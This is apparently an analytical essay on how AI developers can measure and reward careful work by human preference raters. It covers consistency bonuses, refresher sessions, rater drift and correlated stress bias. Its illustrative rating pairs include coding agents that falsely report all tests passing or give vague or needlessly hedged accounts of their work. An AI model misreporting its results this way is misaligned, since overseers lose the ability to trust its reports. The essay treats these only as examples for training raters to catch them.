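A developer that wants to pay for careful work first has to measure it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model the effort of preference raters as a single number, $\eta$, the share of pairs that a rater judges with care. The rater flips a coin on the rest. They compare two ways to estimate $\eta$. An expert can label some of the same pairs, or the rater can judge hidden repeats. The chance of a match in each case is

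$$P(\text{matches expert}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad P(\text{matches own earlier label}) = \frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

where $c$ measures how clearly careful raters and experts favor the same answer, and $\delta$ measures how much careful raters waver. For a single pair,

$$c = 4\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

where $p$ is the probability that a careful rater prefers the first answer and $p_e$ is the probability that an expert does. If both are 60%, $c$ is only 0.04, and a match reveals almost nothing about effort.

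Liu and colleagues estimated these probabilities for four preference datasets. In three of them, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 expert-checked labels to separate careful raters from careless ones reasonably well. They point out that checking a few hundred of the 1,000 labels a rater might produce in a week is impractical, because the company could pay the experts to label the data instead. They recommend repeated pairs, which are cheaper, because two careful people may legitimately prefer different answers.

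However, repeats can't distinguish carelessness from wavering. The 68% match in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would fit raters who took care over 36% of the pairs and never wavered, or raters who took care over 60% of them and had a $\delta$ of 0.4.

Liu and colleagues then compare two contracts. Under a threshold contract, a rater earns a bonus if enough checked labels match. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share that match. In their model, raters dislike unpredictable pay, so a company has to compensate them for the risk of losing money to a chance mismatch. Under the threshold contract, one such mismatch can cost a rater the whole bonus. The company also loses money because it can't see effort directly. As the number of checked labels $n$ grows, this loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ under the linear contract and $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under the threshold contract.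 Going from 100 to 400 checked labels would cut the loss to about a quarter under the linear contract and 44% under the threshold contract. Liu and colleagues support this comparison with proofs and simulations, but not with a trial that paid raters under each contract.

Real projects use threshold bonuses because they are simple to explain. For *CRACKS* (2024), a dataset of underground fault images, annotators earned a base rate of $0.12 per image plus $1 for every batch in which their consistency score passed a threshold. Someone who labeled all 400 images could earn up to $20 in bonuses on top of a basic total of $71.20.

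Paying for consistency would be risky under an honesty-first guideline. Liu and colleagues assume that a careless rater chooses at random, but a hurried rater can be consistent by applying the same shortcut to every pair. The table shows how four idealized raters would do on pairs of agent reports, where half the pairs contain a warranted admission and half contain a needless hedge. The expert has seen the test logs.

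| How the rater chooses | Matches own earlier label | Matches expert |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 50% |
| Always the more confident report | 100% | 50% |
| Always the more hedged report | 100% | 50% |
| By checking the test log | 100% | 100% |

A consistency bonus pays raters as much for using either shortcut as for doing the check, and the shortcuts take a third of the time. Comparing raters' labels with expert labels reveals both shortcuts. Expert labels are also more informative here than in ordinary preference data, because the test log shows which report is accurate. If 95% of careful raters and every expert would choose the same report, $c$ is 0.9, and a few dozen planted pairs could distinguish a rater who checks from one who doesn't.

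The bonus would still have to be large. A rater earning $18 an hour gives up $1 of income by spending another 200 seconds on a check. If checking raises the chance of matching the expert from 50% to 90%, the bonus must be at least $2.50 per matching pair, five times the piece rate, to make up for that $1. Raters on an hourly wage would lose no income by checking, and the developer could use the planted pairs to see which raters use the extra time to check.

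## Whether refresher sessions keep raters following the guideline

Planted pairs with known answers show which raters check the test log. If a developer keeps adding them for months, they can also reveal drift, a gradual change in how a rater applies the same guideline. Many projects try to prevent drift with refresher sessions, in which raters judge shared examples again and compare their answers with a reference. The evidence on these sessions comes mainly from essay scoring, job-performance ratings and language annotation, and no published study appears to have tested a refresher on honesty judgments.

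### What happens in a session

A team that judges coding-agent reports might start a refresher session by having each rater judge the same pairs alone, with the test logs on screen, and write a reason for each choice. Judging alone first keeps a persuasive colleague from swaying the others and records how each rater has been applying the guideline. The raters then see the reference choices, worked out beforehand from the logs and the guideline. They discuss the pairs where they chose differently, and sometimes find that the guideline is unclear. Finally, they judge a few new pairs alone to test whether the lesson carries over.

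A set for an honesty-first guideline needs a mix of pairs, so that raters don't learn that the humbler report always wins:

| Pair of reports | Reference choice | Mistake the pair can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents left two tests failing; one admits it and the other claims that all passed | The admission | Choosing good news |
| All tests passed for both; one agent says so and the other says the bug is "probably" fixed | The plain report | Rewarding a needless hedge |
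| One agent passed every test and confidently says so; the other admits two failures | The confident report | Preferring an admission to finished work |
| Both agents left two tests failing; one names them and the other says that "some tests may need attention" | The report that names them | Accepting a vague admission |

Calibration sets for essay scoring should likewise show that raters can score accurately at every point on the scale, according to *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, a 2019 study from the testing organization ETS. A set of only excellent essays would not reveal a rater who scores poor ones too generously.

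*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives advice on checking AI judges that also suits human raters. It recommends reviewing ordinary cases as well as flagged and borderline ones, because reviewing only disagreements misses the mistakes that everyone makes. It also recommends recalibrating whenever the rubric, response format or model generation changes, so a developer could schedule a session when a new model starts writing the reports, even if the last session was recent.

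A single session is weak evidence about any one rater. Someone who is right 80% of the time will usually score between about 60% and 95% on 20 pairs, so a score of 70% could be drift or chance. Pooling the whole team's answers shows more reliably whether the team has drifted.

### Why raters drift

Fatigue can change a rater's work within an hour or two. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who each labeled 200 photographs in sequence. One was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs, then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers selected these annotators because they drifted, so the cases don't show how common such drift is.

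Preference raters may tire in the same way. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) compared three ways of recording a preference, with five annotators using each. A measure of label quality fell by 0.08 an hour among those who chose between two answers and by 0.03 among those who used sliders to show support, opposition and doubt. If raters are tired but still remember the guideline, a break would probably help them more than a refresher session.

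In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, over about ten weeks. The students had trained on 65 tweets in two rounds and discussed their disagreements between rounds. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. If the researchers calculated this score over all five labels, two students agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the seventh.

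Forgetting could explain this decline, but so could other causes. Two of the students gave the same label to longer runs of tweets as the project went on, which suggests that they were labeling without much thought. The later batches also coincided with university deadlines. Faster labeling doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the students sped up most between the first and second batches, well before agreement fell sharply.

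Abdulmumin and colleagues found that timing predicted agreement best. Tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of each other had an agreement of 0.98, compared with 0.65 for tweets they labeled more than a day apart. But the students labeled close together in time mostly in the early batches, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from that of the passing weeks. They may also have sat together and talked, although the software hid their labels from each other.

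Raters may also adapt to the answers they see. Someone who has read hundreds of hedged reports may stop noticing hedges, or grow so tired of them that they welcome a confident report. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* contains a possible example. One annotator marked 5.6% of recent passages from research papers as annoying in a first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the increase happened between sessions rather than gradually. The researchers had analyzed the first batch before the second began, which might have primed the annotator, or the annotator may have been in a worse mood.

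In that study, the passages appeared in random order, so a change in the annotator's standards affected every kind of passage about equally. Comparisons between kinds were therefore more reliable than the overall rate. Mixing warranted admissions and needless hedges in every batch protects a developer's comparisons in the same way.

Some drift comes from changes in the project. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) describes how labels change when new people join a team or when someone changes the procedure. If a developer adds a tie-break rule halfway through a project, the earlier and later labels follow different guidelines, and retraining raters will not make them comparable. Recording the guideline version with each label at least lets the developer tell them apart.

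Raters don't always drift in the same direction. The scoring company Measurement Inc. summarizes a study that used responses already scored by experts to check raters of school tests over time. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, while raters of short English answers became slightly more severe. Some essay scoring became slightly more severe and some became moderately more lenient. Judging an agent's report against a test log is probably closer to scoring mathematics, while deciding whether an omission is misleading is probably closer to scoring essays.

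### The hypothesis that stress shifts whole teams

If raters drift independently, some of their errors will cancel out, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stress might make many raters drift the same way. Raters who work for the same contractor may share high quotas, insecure contracts and repeated exposure to distressing material. The paper predicts that such raters will increasingly favor answers that validate the user's feelings at once and that delay advice.

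Their model of the effect on the labels is

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\,\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the probability that an unaffected rater prefers a given answer, $f$ is the share of labels that raters make under strain, and $\delta$ is how much strain changes the probability. If 20% of labels come from strained raters and strain adds 15 percentage points, the overall preference shifts by 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove this shift. Correlation between raters also makes the labels less informative. In one illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. All these values are hypothetical.

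The proposed audit looks for traces of strain in trained models. It gives each model 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and ambiguous safety cases, and measures features such as how early an answer validates the user and how often it suggests practical help. Unusually strong validation on the distressing prompts but not on the neutral ones would fit the hypothesis, but it could also come from a developer's deliberate decision to make the model comforting or from a difference in training data.

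Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not collected any rater data, including on stress, how it affects choices, or how strongly preference raters' labels are correlated. Their planned pilot compares three training stages of one open model and tests only whether the measures work. They acknowledge that the pilot can't show what caused any difference, and that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation.

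The paper doesn't cover honesty instructions. Strained raters might also prefer a reassuring false report to an upsetting true one, but that is a further guess. If a whole team developed this preference, raters would still agree with each other in a refresher session, and only comparing their labels with the reference answers would reveal the change. Shorter shifts or less distressing material might then help more than another review of the guideline.

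### What training changes

Trained annotators tend to agree with each other more. *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011) combined 346 agreement rates from 96 studies of language annotation, such as marking the sounds or intonation of recorded speech. Annotators agreed 81% of the time on average in studies that trained them and 70% in studies that did not. The amount of training also mattered, with two days or more counted as intensive and a day or less as light.

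| Training | All studies | Marking sounds | Marking intonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 86% | 78% | 93% |
| Light | 75% | 67% | 83% |
| None | 70% | 26% | 83% |

These comparisons are not randomized. Studies that aimed to find the limits of agreement often used untrained annotators, so the untrained groups may have faced different tasks. Some figures also rest on little data, such as the 26%, which comes from about three agreement rates. Only about a third of the studies reported whether annotators were trained. Light training was no better than none for intonation, so a half-hour refresher might do little for a difficult judgment.

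Developers want more than agreement from an honesty guideline, and research on job-performance ratings measures accuracy more directly. *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024) traces the development of frame-of-reference training, which gives raters a standard for each quality they judge so that they share an idea of good and bad performance. Researchers proposed it in 1981 because teaching raters to avoid common rating errors had produced inconsistent results. Like a refresher session, it compares a rater's judgments with a common standard.

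Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, reviewed four kinds of training, including frame-of-reference training, and examined rating accuracy and biases such as leniency. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, repeated the analysis with over four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. But managers who rate employees usually can't check a log, so their task may depend more on shared standards than the login example does.

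*Rater training* reports an experiment that compared the separate parts of this training with a control group. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them improved it further. The teaching content made raters agree more but did not make them more accurate than the control group. Clark and colleagues likewise found that people learning to spot machine-written text gained more from practice with feedback than from written advice. A refresher in which a manager only rereads the honesty guideline aloud could therefore make a team's ratings more uniform without making the team better at recognizing a false report.

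### How long the effect lasts

Most projects have little evidence for the interval they choose between sessions. Bayerl and Paul cite research on language-proficiency ratings suggesting that training effects may not last long, and they recommend retraining at regular intervals. They also cite a study of speech ratings in which experienced listeners were more reliable than newly trained ones, whether or not the experienced listeners had been trained. The effects of long practice may therefore last longer than those of a training course.

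The ETS study of GRE essays is the clearest test of how often raters need a session. The researchers varied how often 46 experienced raters calibrated as each scored up to 630 essays. The effect of first-day calibration lasted through at least three scoring days. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* concludes that daily calibration may be unnecessary and that calibrating less often is unlikely to reduce accuracy.

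Three days is short compared with a labeling project that runs for months, and these raters already had experience with a stable scoring guide. The mix of good and poor essays also differed from what they normally see, and accuracy may have depended on the type of essay question. The result is evidence against a refresher every morning, but it doesn't show whether a monthly one is enough. In the Setswana project, agreement fell most sharply about four weeks after the main labeling began, with no later training reported. This is weak support for a monthly schedule, because the project had only three students and the fall had several possible causes.

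A poor score in a refresher session may still be a reason to check a rater's recent labels. In an earlier ETS study, *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring* (Ricker-Pedley, 2011), 45 raters scored a calibration set of 75 essays and then 100 more essays whose correct scores had been established beforehand. Raters who did better on the first set tended to do better on the second. This doesn't show that calibration made anyone more accurate, since careful people would do well on both.

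### Sessions in AI preference projects

All 15 annotators in Du's study of AI preferences had two hours of training, practiced on 100 examples with feedback and attended regular calibration sessions. Because no group went without the calibration sessions, the study can't show what they contributed. Annotators who used sliders agreed with each other more than those who made simple choices (0.79 against 0.67 on average), but that difference might be larger or smaller without the sessions.

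Testing a refresher would be fairly cheap. A developer could train all raters on the honesty-first guideline, then randomly assign half to weekly sessions and give the other half the same practice pairs without the reference answers or discussion. Both groups would get practice because practice alone may improve accuracy. Both would also do the same paid work, with planted pairs mixed in.

Suppose that after two months the raters with sessions choose correctly on 85% of planted pairs and the others on 75%. Detecting that difference takes about 250 independent judgments per group, by the formula used earlier for two shares. With 20 planted pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.05 between one rater's judgments, the requirement rises to about 480 judgments, or 24 raters per group. Adding a third group with monthly sessions would also test the schedule, but the difference between weekly and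 monthly sessions is probably smaller and would take more raters to detect.

### When raters agree on the wrong answer

Many projects judge a session by whether agreement rises afterward, which can be misleading. If a share $q$ of raters chooses the correct report in a pair, the chance that two randomly chosen raters agree is

$$P(\text{agree}) = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

The formula gives the same result whether a team is mostly right or mostly wrong, as these invented outcomes for the clean and candid reports show.

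| Situation | Raters who choose the candid report | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 40% | 52% |
| After a discussion that settles on the clean report | 10% | 82% |
| After comparing both reports with the test log | 90% | 82% |

A group discussion without a reference can easily produce the second outcome, because most raters preferred the clean report at the start. In studies of intonation, Bayerl and Paul found groups that agreed more internally than with each other. Experts agreed 87% of the time, as did novices, but mixed groups agreed only 78% of the time. The experts and novices evidently judged the recordings differently, and we can't tell from their agreement rates which group was right.

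Testing the reward model may not expose the problem either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that developers usually check a reward model against held-out labels, and if those labels come from the same raters, the model will score well for reproducing any bias the raters share.

The reference answers therefore need a source outside the team, such as the test log or an expert who has run the code. Someone also has to check these answers, because if they always treat hedging as better, the sessions will teach raters to favor overhedging more consistently, much as OpenAI's request for epistemic humility may have done. The planted pairs used to measure the result should be new to the raters, since a team that has discussed the same login report five times will get it right from memory.
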